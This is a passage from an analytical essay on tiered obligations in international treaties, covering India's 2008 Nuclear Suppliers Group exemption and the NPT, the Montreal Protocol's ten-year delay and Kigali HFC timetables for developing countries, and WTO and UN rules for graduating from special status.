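India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. According to the United Nations' *Security Council condemns nuclear tests by India and Pakistan* (1998), Pakistan said it had been left with no choice, and the Council voted unanimously to condemn both countries' tests.

*Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* condemned the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan and demanded an end to testing. It called on both countries to stop their weapons programmes, not to deploy any weapons, and to stop developing nuclear missiles and producing bomb material. It also urged them to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions", which could only mean as non-nuclear-weapon states. In paragraph 11, the Council recalled that under the NPT "India or Pakistan cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon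 State". The treaty's definition already excluded them, so the Council was closing off a political argument more than deciding a legal one. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the same five states that have this status.

The resolution only "encourages" other governments to block exports that might help either country's weapons or missiles, and it sets no penalty for ignoring its demands. Foreign ministers of the G8 industrial powers backed it six days later, in a communiqué that the Acronym Institute's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998) reproduces. Neither India nor Pakistan gave up its weapons or joined the treaty. Supplier governments continued to refuse sales, and some tightened their policies. From March 2002, Britain refused every application to export to India any item on the suppliers' main control list, according to the Acronym Institute's *UK Nuclear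 Trade Policy (India)* (2008).

### How India got its exemption

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to pursue full cooperation in civil nuclear energy. This required a change in American law, which Congress began with the Hyde Act of December 2006, and a bilateral agreement, which the two governments concluded in July 2007. India had meanwhile drawn up a plan to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones, and on 1 August 2008 the IAEA Board approved an inspection agreement for the civil sites. The remaining obstacle was the suppliers' 1992 rule, which they could waive only by consensus.

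The 45 suppliers met in Vienna on 4 September 2008 to discuss an American draft of the exemption for India. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted trade to end if India tested again, and a ban on selling it technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, since both processes can yield bomb material as well as reactor fuel. India insisted on a "clean" exemption, without such conditions. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied by telephone, and the meeting ran into an extra day. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated his country's moratorium on testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, apparently the last to object, gave way on 6 September after slight changes to the text.

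The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) sets out what India undertook to do:

- separate its civil sites from the rest and put them under IAEA inspection;
- sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, for those civil sites;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology away from states that lack it;
- bring its export controls into line with the suppliers' guidelines;
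- continue its moratorium on testing, and work towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

In return, suppliers may sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use at inspected civil sites. Older guidelines, under which suppliers should exercise restraint, still apply to enrichment and reprocessing equipment.

The suppliers did not agree on what would happen if India tested again. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The text only provides for a meeting if any supplier thinks one is needed. Since the group acts by consensus, a single government could then block a group decision to cut India off. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a research institute in Washington, pointed out that the decision also omitted a rumoured regular review of India's compliance. Suppliers only tell one another about their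 sales. American law is stricter and requires US trade to end after a test unless the president intervenes.

Congress quickly approved the bilateral agreement, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The Senate rejected an amendment stating that trade would stop if India resumed testing. Britain dropped its blanket refusal of licences. In 2011, however, the suppliers partly reversed their 2008 decision by making NPT membership a condition of enrichment and reprocessing exports. India's foreign minister, S.M. Krishna, complained to parliament that the 2008 decision had given India a special status with full knowledge that it was outside the treaty. He said there was "no question" of India joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state, The Hindu reported.

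Some of the trade was slow to begin. Australia, which holds about 28% of the world's uranium, signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014. The two governments did not complete the last administrative step until 9 July 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026).

### A reward for staying out, or a way to bring India under some rules

Critics saw the exemption as a reward for refusing to join the NPT. After the Vienna meeting, one diplomat commented to Reuters, "NPT RIP?", and another said that nobody had clapped. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accused the United States of strong-arming the six objectors and said that the exemption violated the NPT's rules.

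It is doubtful that the exemption broke the treaty. Article III requires inspection of exported nuclear material, which the exemption preserves, and the rule that the suppliers waived was their own. The complaint about fairness is much harder to answer. Japan renounced the bomb and opened all its civil nuclear material to inspectors. India now buys from the same sellers while keeping a weapons sector that no inspector enters, and imported fuel for its power stations may leave more of its own uranium for bombs. According to O'Mahoney's research, Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the treaty partly because suppliers had warned that they might not sell to countries outside it. India's nuclear explosion had prompted that warning, and 34 years later the suppliers allowed India to buy without joining.

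Rice defended the exemption as a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". India was not going to disarm, and decades of refusing nuclear trade with it had not changed that. The exemption extended inspection to more of India's reactors and committed it to the suppliers' export rules, which matter because a country that can build a bomb can also sell the means to others. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) welcomed the recognition of India as "a state with advanced nuclear technology", a phrase that avoids both of the NPT's categories, nuclear-weapon state and non-nuclear-weapon state.

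India gave up less than the list of undertakings suggests. It had already stopped testing, and Mukherjee's statement repeated existing positions. India also chose which sites to call civil, and the Arms Control Association judged that wider inspection powers would be largely symbolic in a country with a separate military sector. On the whole, the suppliers conceded more than they obtained, because India kept the nuclear weapons program that had made it ineligible. The damage to the treaty's membership was smaller than critics feared, if only because almost every other state had already joined and could not easily copy India. A government that had ratified in the 1970s under pressure from its suppliers could still reasonably feel cheated.

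### India's unsettled bid for a seat

India may buy from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group but has no say in the group's rules. It applied to join, but the June 2016 plenary in Seoul ended without a decision, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). The members said only that they would keep discussing states outside the NPT. Candidates normally have to belong to the NPT or a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone and accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, according to *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in Pakistan's The News.

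The United States, Russia, France and Britain support India's application. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and China as the main obstacles. All five object that India is outside the NPT, and China adds that the group should consider Pakistan at the same time. The group decides by consensus, so any one of them can block India. The consensus rule also makes India's admission more consequential, because India could then block Pakistan.

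India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group made little progress in 2026. Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to the bid when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Bratislava in June, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The group's account of its work since 2022, which Tropepi gave to the NPT review conference in May, does not mention India.

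### Pakistan without an exemption

Pakistan tested in the same month as India and is subject to the same demands under resolution 1172. Like India, it has applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group has turned both countries away because they are not in the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But Pakistan has never had an exemption from the group's 1992 rule, so it cannot buy the nuclear goods that India can.

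The treaty gives no reason to treat India and Pakistan differently. Pakistan's export record probably explains part of the difference. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran began secretly acquiring enrichment-related technology from Pakistani suppliers in the 1980s, whereas Singh could speak in 2008 of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". The United States also campaigned on India's behalf for three years. In the 1980s it had ignored Pakistan's bomb programme because Pakistan was supporting the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, but that leniency depended on the war and never became a written right to trade.

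By now the legal category and the commercial terms have drifted well apart, as the suppliers' rules show:

| State | Category under the NPT's definition | Inspection | Reactors and fuel from NSG members | Enrichment and reprocessing technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five | Nuclear-weapon state | Voluntary, at sites they offer | Yes | Possible, with restraint |
| Japan, as an ordinary NPT member | Non-nuclear-weapon state | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Yes | Possible, with restraint |
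| India | Non-nuclear-weapon state, outside the treaty | Civil sites that India has listed | Yes, since 2008, for those sites | No, under the 2011 rules |
| Pakistan and Israel | Non-nuclear-weapon state, outside the treaty | Some sites only | Mostly barred by the 1992 rule | No |

### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so unlike Israel, India and Pakistan, it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. On 12 March 1993, following suspicions that it had broken the treaty, it announced that it would withdraw. Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". On 1 April, the IAEA declared North Korea in noncompliance with its inspection duties. North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed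 with the United States to give up its weapons programme.

That agreement collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that only one day of its old notice remained and that it would be out of the treaty the next day. The treaty's members have never settled whether a government can pause its notice for almost ten years and then serve only the last day. The Arms Control Association argues that later UN and IAEA calls for North Korea to return show that it is outside the treaty, but the UN disarmament office still counts it as a member.

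Whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty affects what it is guilty of but would not improve its status. If it is still a member, its weapons violate Article II. If it has left, it is in the same position as the other three states that acquired weapons after the cutoff. Leaving the question open probably suits the other members, who would otherwise have to concede that a state can break the treaty and then leave, or claim authority over a government that ignores them. Some members have tried to make leaving less attractive. The 2005 review conference discussed how to stop a departing state from using technology it had acquired as a member, but ended without agreement.

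North Korea promised in September 2005 to abandon its weapons and return to the treaty, but it has done neither. In April 2026 the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2026) again demanded that it disarm, and said it could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state, "nor any special status of any kind". The last phrase goes beyond anything in resolution 1172 and would rule out an arrangement like India's as well as a place among the five nuclear-weapon states.

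### States that disarmed and joined in the lower class

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Two years later its government admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. Observers linked the decision to the approaching end of apartheid rule, so pressure from the treaty was at most one reason among several.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had nuclear weapons on their territory as Soviet republics. After the Soviet Union broke up, they signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992 and committed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. The break-up could have raised the number of recognised nuclear-weapon states to eight, but it stayed at five.

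Ukraine was the last of the three to accede, on 5 December 1994. On the same day Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its independence and borders. Russia broke that promise, most drastically with its 2022 invasion. The invasion has made such assurances less persuasive as a reason to disarm, though it does not prove that Ukraine could have kept and used the Soviet weapons.

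States that gave up their nuclear weapons have had more influence within the nonproliferation regime than most states that acquired them after the cutoff. In 1995 South Africa and Indonesia proposed tying the NPT's permanent extension to a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, and the conference adopted both. Belarus was among the governments that approved India's exemption, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), and could have blocked it under the group's consensus rule. Kazakhstan chaired the group in 2019 and 2020.

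South Africa chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2025 and hosted its annual plenary in Cape Town that July. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting*, Foreign Minister Lamola told the delegates that South Africa's support for the NPT and the suppliers' rules came from the country's own history. The group had 48 member governments by then, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2025), and India was not one of them.

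## The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries

India never joined the NPT, but it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, a year after China. Both countries could make their own CFCs, and both stayed out at first, even though the 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. They joined after the parties met in London in 1990 and added funding, a commitment on technology and a new voting rule.

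### Who could delay, and from what level

The Article 5 threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person a year applies to the Annex A substances, which are five CFCs and the halons found in fire extinguishers. In the current text from UNEP, a developing country qualifies for the delay if its consumption is below the threshold on the day the Protocol enters into force for it, or at any later time until 1 January 1999. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, so a tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6.

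The Protocol's definitions do not include the "basic domestic needs" that justify the delay. A qualifying country's CFC use may grow during the ten years, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per person. When the controls begin, the country measures its cuts from that limit or from its average use in 1995–97, whichever is lower. Other parties measure their CFC cuts from 1986, which was over before anyone signed. The developing countries' baseline years were still to come, so a government could raise its baseline by using more CFCs then.

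### The limits for a country of 50 million people

For example, a developing country of 50 million people that used an average of 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in 1995–97, and no halons, used 0.2 kilograms per person a year. At 0.3 kilograms per person, it would have used 15,000 tonnes a year. The lower figure, 10,000 tonnes, becomes its baseline, and 15,000 tonnes is its annual ceiling until the controls begin.

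The country's dates are ten years later than those in the timetable that the parties adopted in London, which appears in *Annex I* (1990) from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol. The freeze for other parties took effect on 1 July 1989, so this country's freeze began on 1 July 1999. The London cuts of 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997 and 100% in 2000 applied to it in 2005, 2007 and 2010. The Ozone Secretariat's summary table, *Annex A*, gives the same dates.

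One London provision moved the accounting period to calendar years without changing the yearly rate. It allowed 150% of the annual limit over the 18 months from July 1991 to December 1992. With the ten-year delay, it allowed the example country 15,000 tonnes from July 2001 to December 2002.

| From | Yearly limit for the example country | Yearly limit for a rich country that used 10,000 tonnes in 1986 |
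|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 15,000 tonnes (the ceiling) | 10,000 tonnes |
| 1 January 1994 | 15,000 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |
| 1 January 1996 | 15,000 tonnes | Zero, except for agreed essential uses |
| 1 July 1999 | 10,000 tonnes | Zero |
| 1 January 2005 | 5,000 tonnes | Zero |
| 1 January 2007 | 1,500 tonnes | Zero |
| 1 January 2010 | Zero, except for agreed essential uses | Zero |

The rich countries' dates in the table are earlier than the London ones because in Copenhagen in 1992 the parties replaced the London steps with a 75% cut in 1994 and a ban in 1996 (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The developing countries' timetable still followed London, so the "ten-year" delay lasted ten years for the freeze but 14 for the ban. Between its freeze and its ban, the example country could use 69,500 tonnes in all, compared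 with 50,000 for the rich country with the same baseline.

The parties set separate delays for chemicals added later. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, kept the ten-year delay, with bans in 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones. The delay for HCFCs, which harm ozone less than CFCs and often replaced them, was at first much longer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that developing countries originally had until 2016 to freeze their HCFC use and until 2040 to end it. The parties later moved the freeze to 2013 and the ban to 2030, with a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. The parties could therefore shorten a long delay even if it was the reason a country had joined.

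### Supplies for countries that made no CFCs

Permission to keep using a chemical is worth little to a country that cannot buy it, and a delay in rules on AI chips would likewise be worth little to a country that could not buy the chips. Most developing countries made few CFCs or none, and factories in the rich countries were about to close. The parties therefore let those factories produce extra for developing countries. Under the London terms, a producing country could exceed its limit by 10% of its 1986 output, and by 15% once its own ban began. A country that made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could still make 15,000 tonnes a year for developing countries after its ban began.

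In 1999 the parties replaced that flat percentage with a declining one. The consolidated text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), uses each producer's average output for developing countries in 1995–97 as the baseline. It allows 80% of that baseline from 2003, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007 and nothing from 2010. The last three steps match the developing countries' own cuts, so supply and permitted use would fall together. If a developing country could not get enough of the controlled substances before its controls began, it could notify the Secretariat, and the next meeting of the parties would decide what to do.

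### Why India and China stayed out, and what they asked for

According to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the delay alone failed to attract most developing countries because protecting the ozone layer was a low priority for them, and the delay postponed the cost of switching to other chemicals without covering it. The original Article 5 (available from UNEP) committed the parties only to "facilitate" access to substitutes, aid and credit, without specifying an amount or creating a fund.

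The Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out by letting parties trade the controlled chemicals only with other parties. This gave countries that imported CFCs a good reason to join. It put much less pressure on China and India, which made their own and could have supplied other countries outside the treaty. Mexico was the only developing country producing CFCs that signed at the start. Before the London meeting, the only other major CFC users among the developing members were Nigeria and Venezuela. India and China were then forecast to account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008.

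India and China wanted the countries that had caused the damage to pay for the switch and to share the technology for making substitutes. India also wanted developing countries' duties to depend on this help. The parties agreed in London to set up the Multilateral Fund and wrote the link between duties and help into Article 5. Under that article, a developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet its duties because money or technology has fallen short. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met and decided what to do.

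The London meeting also changed the voting rule. The parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical that the Protocol already covers, and the decision binds every member six months later without ratification. Before London, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the world's consumption, which favoured the big users. Now the majority must include most of the developing countries and most of the others. Neither group can impose a timetable on the other, but no single country has a veto like the one each of the five nuclear-weapon states has over NPT amendments.

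DeSombre credits the Fund with bringing in China, India and eventually almost all developing countries. The timing supports her, since the delay and the trade limits dated from 1987 and had not been enough to bring them in. But the Fund, the voting rule and the technology clause all came out of the same meeting, so the timing does not separate their effects.

The technology also improved while the developing countries waited. DuPont, a leading CFC maker, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. By 1988 it and other companies were announcing competitively priced replacements for some uses. Other replacements cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, and companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed buyers. Developing countries could switch after customers in rich countries had paid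 for much of this early work. A delay offers this advantage only if others have to switch first.

### How the Multilateral Fund spends its money

The Fund pays the extra cost that a developing country faces in doing without the controlled chemicals. For example, it might pay to convert a refrigerator factory or retrain refrigerator technicians. A committee of 14 governments, half from each tier, decides on the projects. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each tier. At its third meeting, the committee rejected all the work programmes submitted by the agencies that carry out its projects, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

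By early 1999, according to DeSombre, rich countries had paid more than $847 million into the Fund and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The committee expected these projects to end the use of more than 119,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, and about a third of the planned reductions had already happened. Much of the money went to companies in the donor countries that sold the new equipment and chemicals, so the donors also had a commercial interest in the Fund.

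The United States at first opposed the Fund because it feared setting a precedent, and the Fund did set one. Every major global environmental agreement that followed, up to the time DeSombre wrote, included a promise to pay developing countries' extra costs. She saw a danger that countries would delay steps they might otherwise have taken, hoping someone else would pay. She also noted that the ozone fund was modest compared with what climate change would require.

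Raising the money has become harder. For 2024–2026 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest sum in the Fund's history, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The Protocol's expert panel estimated that 2027–2029 would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat described that amount as adequate, but it is about 57% of the panel's lower figure. A developing country could cite the shortfall in a notice under Article 5.

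### Use rose before it fell

The delay allowed CFC use in developing countries to grow. The Ozone Secretariat's 1997 *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Parties* records a speaker's warning that use of ozone-depleting chemicals had doubled in some of these countries in recent years. The speaker also praised Thailand and Cameroon for moving to end their CFC use ahead of schedule. Mexico and Venezuela had shown an early interest in following the rich countries' timetable, and DeSombre reports that they partly did so.

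China's halon industry shows how the delay and the Fund could work against each other. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while building others to increase its output, which the rules then allowed. By the end of the decade China made 90% of the world's halons, and global halon emissions were rising 3% a year even though rich countries had stopped using them. A large producer could also bargain for more money, since the other parties had more to lose if it kept producing. Malaysia said in 1999 that it would have to put off its planned CFC phase-out unless it got more funding.

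The Fund's committee gradually closed these gaps. It refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995, and it barred developing countries from building new ones after December 1995. A country also had to show that its overall use of a chemical was falling before it could get money to close or convert a plant that made it. In 1994 the parties had decided that a country would lose its Article 5 privileges if it failed to report its baseline data within a year of the committee accepting its national plan. Before these rules, few governments had much reason to hold back, because CFCs were cheap and safe to handle and the Fund would probably pay for the switch in the end.

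China hosted the parties' meeting in late 1999. Its environment minister, Xie Zhenhua, told delegates that developing countries had made important strides towards the July 1999 freeze, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 11th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. DeSombre, writing at about the same time, thought it was unclear whether the big producers would ever stop production, and at what price.

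Developing countries did largely stop using CFCs. Meg Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, told the November 2026 meeting that the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Her figure covers many chemicals and both developed and developing countries, so it is not a measure of how many developing countries met the 2010 deadline. Still, it could not be so high if China, India or Brazil had gone on using CFCs at close to their old rates.

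### Smuggling

The difference in dates also created a black market. After 1996, CFCs were illegal to make for ordinary use in rich countries but still legal and cheap in much of the world. Recycled CFCs remained legal everywhere, and inspectors could not easily tell them from new ones. Industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use were smuggled. In some American ports, only narcotics exceeded smuggled CFCs in value. Jerry Mahlman, a US government atmospheric scientist, warned that a cheating rate of 10% could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

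The delay provided part of the supply of smuggled CFCs, and critics blamed it for the trade, but DeSombre thought that demand in rich countries mattered more. The United States taxed CFCs at $5.35 a pound by 1995, and converting a car's air conditioner to another coolant cost between $200 and $800, so a garage that refilled it with smuggled CFCs could undercut its competitors. Observers traced much of the contraband to Russia, which was not an Article 5 party and had fallen behind on the ordinary timetable. DeSombre expected the trade to shrink as old cars were scrapped, and judged that its harm was far smaller than the benefits of the taxes and the delay. In 1997 the parties agreed on a licensing system for imports and exports, to start in 2000. In November 2026 they failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade.

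### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Scientists discovered a more serious breach after the delay had ended. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later another team, using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions dropped sharply after the findings were published and the Chinese authorities began a crackdown.

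The grace period did not permit any of this, because China's ban had applied since 2010. The episode is more relevant to enforcement. The Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and scientists found what the reports had missed by sampling the air. This took them several years, and they could not say where the rest of the increase came from.

Monitoring still has gaps. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee approved pilot projects to improve it, according to the Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*, but the parties could not agree that November on how to run new measuring stations in countries that lack them. There is also an unexplained mismatch between the amount of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere and the amount governments report.

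### Four timetables for HFCs

Many users of CFCs and HCFCs switched to HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. In Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to cut HFCs as well, this time dividing each of the two tiers into two groups.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, explains that some alternatives to HFCs work poorly in very hot weather. Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, therefore got a later start than other developing countries. Five countries in eastern Europe and central Asia, including Russia, got slightly easier terms than other developed countries. The treaty text names neither group but lets the parties decide which countries may use the alternative schedules.

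The baselines and limits below come from the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's edition of the *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). They are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much it warms the climate.

| Group | Baseline | Yearly limit as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | Average HFC use in 2011–13, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
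| Russia and four other countries in eastern Europe and central Asia | Average HFC use in 2011–13, plus 25% of the HCFC baseline | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Average HFC use in 2020–22, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
| India and nine other hot countries | Average HFC use in 2024–26, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

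The HCFC part of the formula lets countries replace their remaining HCFCs with HFCs. Suppose a developing country on China's timetable used HFCs equivalent to 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–22, and had an HCFC baseline of 4 million tonnes. Its HFC baseline is 8 million plus 65% of 4 million, or 10.6 million tonnes. The 2024 freeze at this baseline therefore let its HFC use grow by almost a third. By 2045 its limit will fall to about 2.1 million tonnes.

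The delays under Kigali vary more between countries than the old ten-year delay did. China's first cut comes ten years after America's, and India's comes 13 years after. India and the other hot countries wait longest but must eventually cut by 85%, compared with 80% for other developing countries. They may also claim exemptions for some uses because of the heat.

The early results are fairly good. The final version of the note, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Consumption in developing countries began to fall that year, well before the treaty required any cut from them. But according to EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, 14 of 122 countries with recent data had reported using more than their baseline. Some of those reports covered 2023,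 before the freeze applied, and the Secretariat says a few countries had made mistakes in their baseline data, though neither necessarily explains all 14 cases.

By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica. From 2033, countries that have ratified it must stop trading HFCs with those that haven't. India and the other hot countries have no HFC limit until 2028, and 2026 is the last of the three years used to calculate their baseline.

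## How a special tier comes to an end

Graduation is a party's move from a tier with lighter duties to the ordinary one. Depending on the treaty, it happens on an end date, at an automatic threshold, by a vote or by the country's own declaration, and some treaties make no provision for it. The HFC timetables under the Montreal Protocol all end in deep cuts, but no clause moves a country to a stricter timetable when it becomes rich. Singapore and South Korea follow the same schedule as Nigeria, and Qatar and Kuwait have the later one for hot countries.

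### Leaving the ozone treaty's developing tier

According to UNEP's *Decision IV/7*, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided in 1992 to judge applications for developing-country status one at a time instead of writing general criteria. Developing countries that used too much CFC and halon per person still fell outside the grace period. A 1993 UNEP meeting paper lists nine such countries, including South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Malta. Some were also on the list of contributors to the Multilateral Fund.

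Better data could move a country to a different tier. Malta sent in figures in March 1993 showing that its use per person was under the limit, and the parties moved it and Bahrain into the developing tier that year, as UNEP's *Decision V/4* records. A year later the parties agreed rules for such moves in UNEP's *Decision VI/5*. A reclassified country got what remained of the ten-year delay, but the parties urged it not to ask the Fund to pay for its national programme.

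All nine countries eventually entered the developing tier. Seven were still there in March 2014, according to a list in US regulations that FindLaw reproduces. UNEP's text of Article 5 sets no date after the 1999 qualifying deadline for checking whether a country still belongs in the tier.

The other two, Malta and Cyprus, had left at their own request. UNEP's *Decisions on definitions and classification* lists five such requests. *Decision XII/12* released Slovenia in 2000, and *Decision XVI/40* released Malta in 2004. Cyprus asked in 2005. Romania took on the ordinary duties from 2008 under *Decision XIX/19*, and Croatia did so from 2014 under *Decision XXV/16*. All five joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013. EU law required faster phase-outs anyway, so they gave up little by leaving. Between 1996 and 2004, six other countries, including Georgia and South Africa, applied for developing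 status, and all six have it today.

The lack of a graduation rule did little harm for CFCs, because the delay ended for every country in 2010. But in 2016 the parties used the same list for HFCs, so Singapore's limit for the 2040s depends on a classification based on its use of other chemicals in the 1990s.

### Graduation by income

The WTO's agreement on subsidies bans subsidies that a firm receives only if it exports, but it exempted a list of poorer members. Each member's exemption would end automatically when its national income reached $1,000 per person. In 2001 ministers made the exemption easier to keep by requiring that income exceed $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three years in a row before it ended.

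The WTO's *Updating GNP per capita for Members listed in Annex VII(b)* (2013) shows how the test works in practice. India's income per person in 2011 was $1,521 in current dollars but $966 in 1990 dollars, so India remained exempt. Egypt had been above $1,000 for three years and dropped off the list. Indonesia was richer than Egypt by 2011 but stayed on the list because it had been above $1,000 for only two years. Guyana was above $1,000 in 2009 and 2010, then fell to $928.

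India graduated at the end of 2016. It should have been winding down its export subsidies by then, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021) shows that it was expanding them. In 2015 it had created a scheme that gave exporters credits worth up to 5% of their sales abroad. The United States brought a complaint in 2018.

India accepted that it had graduated but argued that it still had time to phase out its export subsidies. The agreement gave developing countries in general eight years to do so, and India said its eight years began on graduation and ran until 2025. Egypt and Sri Lanka agreed. Otherwise, they said, the better-off developing countries would have had eight years to adjust while the poorest had to stop at once. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that the eight years had started for everyone on 1 January 1995. That was the plain meaning of the text, though Egypt and Sri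 Lanka were right that it produced a strange result. The ruling never became binding because India appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

The United Nations removes countries from its list of least developed countries more carefully. Every three years it compares countries on income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. In 2024 the income test was $1,088 or less for joining the list and $1,306 or more for leaving it, according to UN DESA (2025). To leave, a country must pass the test on two of the three measures at two consecutive reviews. The gap between the thresholds keeps one good or bad year from moving a country on or off the list. Countries also get notice. Laos left the list on 24 November 2026, as the WTO (2026) reported,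 five years after the General Assembly approved the move.

### An end date that has moved three times

Least developed countries do not have to apply most of the WTO's rules on patents and other intellectual property. The exemption was due to expire at the end of 2005. Members extended it to 2013, then to 2021, and then to 2034.

Each time, the poorest countries asked for more than rich members would give, according to OECD Development Matters' *Least Developed Countries have 13 years to meet global trade rules* (2021). Third World Network reported that in October 2020 Chad, acting for the group, requested an exemption for as long as a country remained on the UN list and for 12 years afterwards. The WTO's decision, *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021), ends the exemption on 1 July 2034 or on the day a country leaves the list, whichever comes first. It also preserves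 the group's right to ask for another extension.

A temporary exemption will thus have lasted at least 39 years for some countries. The end date has mainly served to set the time of the next negotiation, in which the rich members have the stronger position because the exemption lapses if nobody renews it. They have never let it lapse, probably because the poorest countries are such small markets that the exemption costs foreign patent holders little. They have been less generous to countries that graduate. In March 2026 trade ministers again failed to agree on extended special treatment for those countries, according to IISD.

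### Countries that classify themselves

For most other purposes, a WTO member is a developing country if it says it is. The agreements contain no legal definition of the term, as National Board of Trade Sweden's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* explains. The status brings longer transition periods, lighter commitments and help implementing the rules. China joined as a developing country in 2001 and has since become the world's largest exporter of goods.

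The first Trump administration wanted large developing countries to give up these benefits. In March 2019, China, India and eight others submitted a paper opposing the sorting of developing countries into groups. Brazil and South Korea said that year that they would not claim special treatment in future negotiations. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO talks. This removed a point of contention with the United States, according to Fortune (2025).

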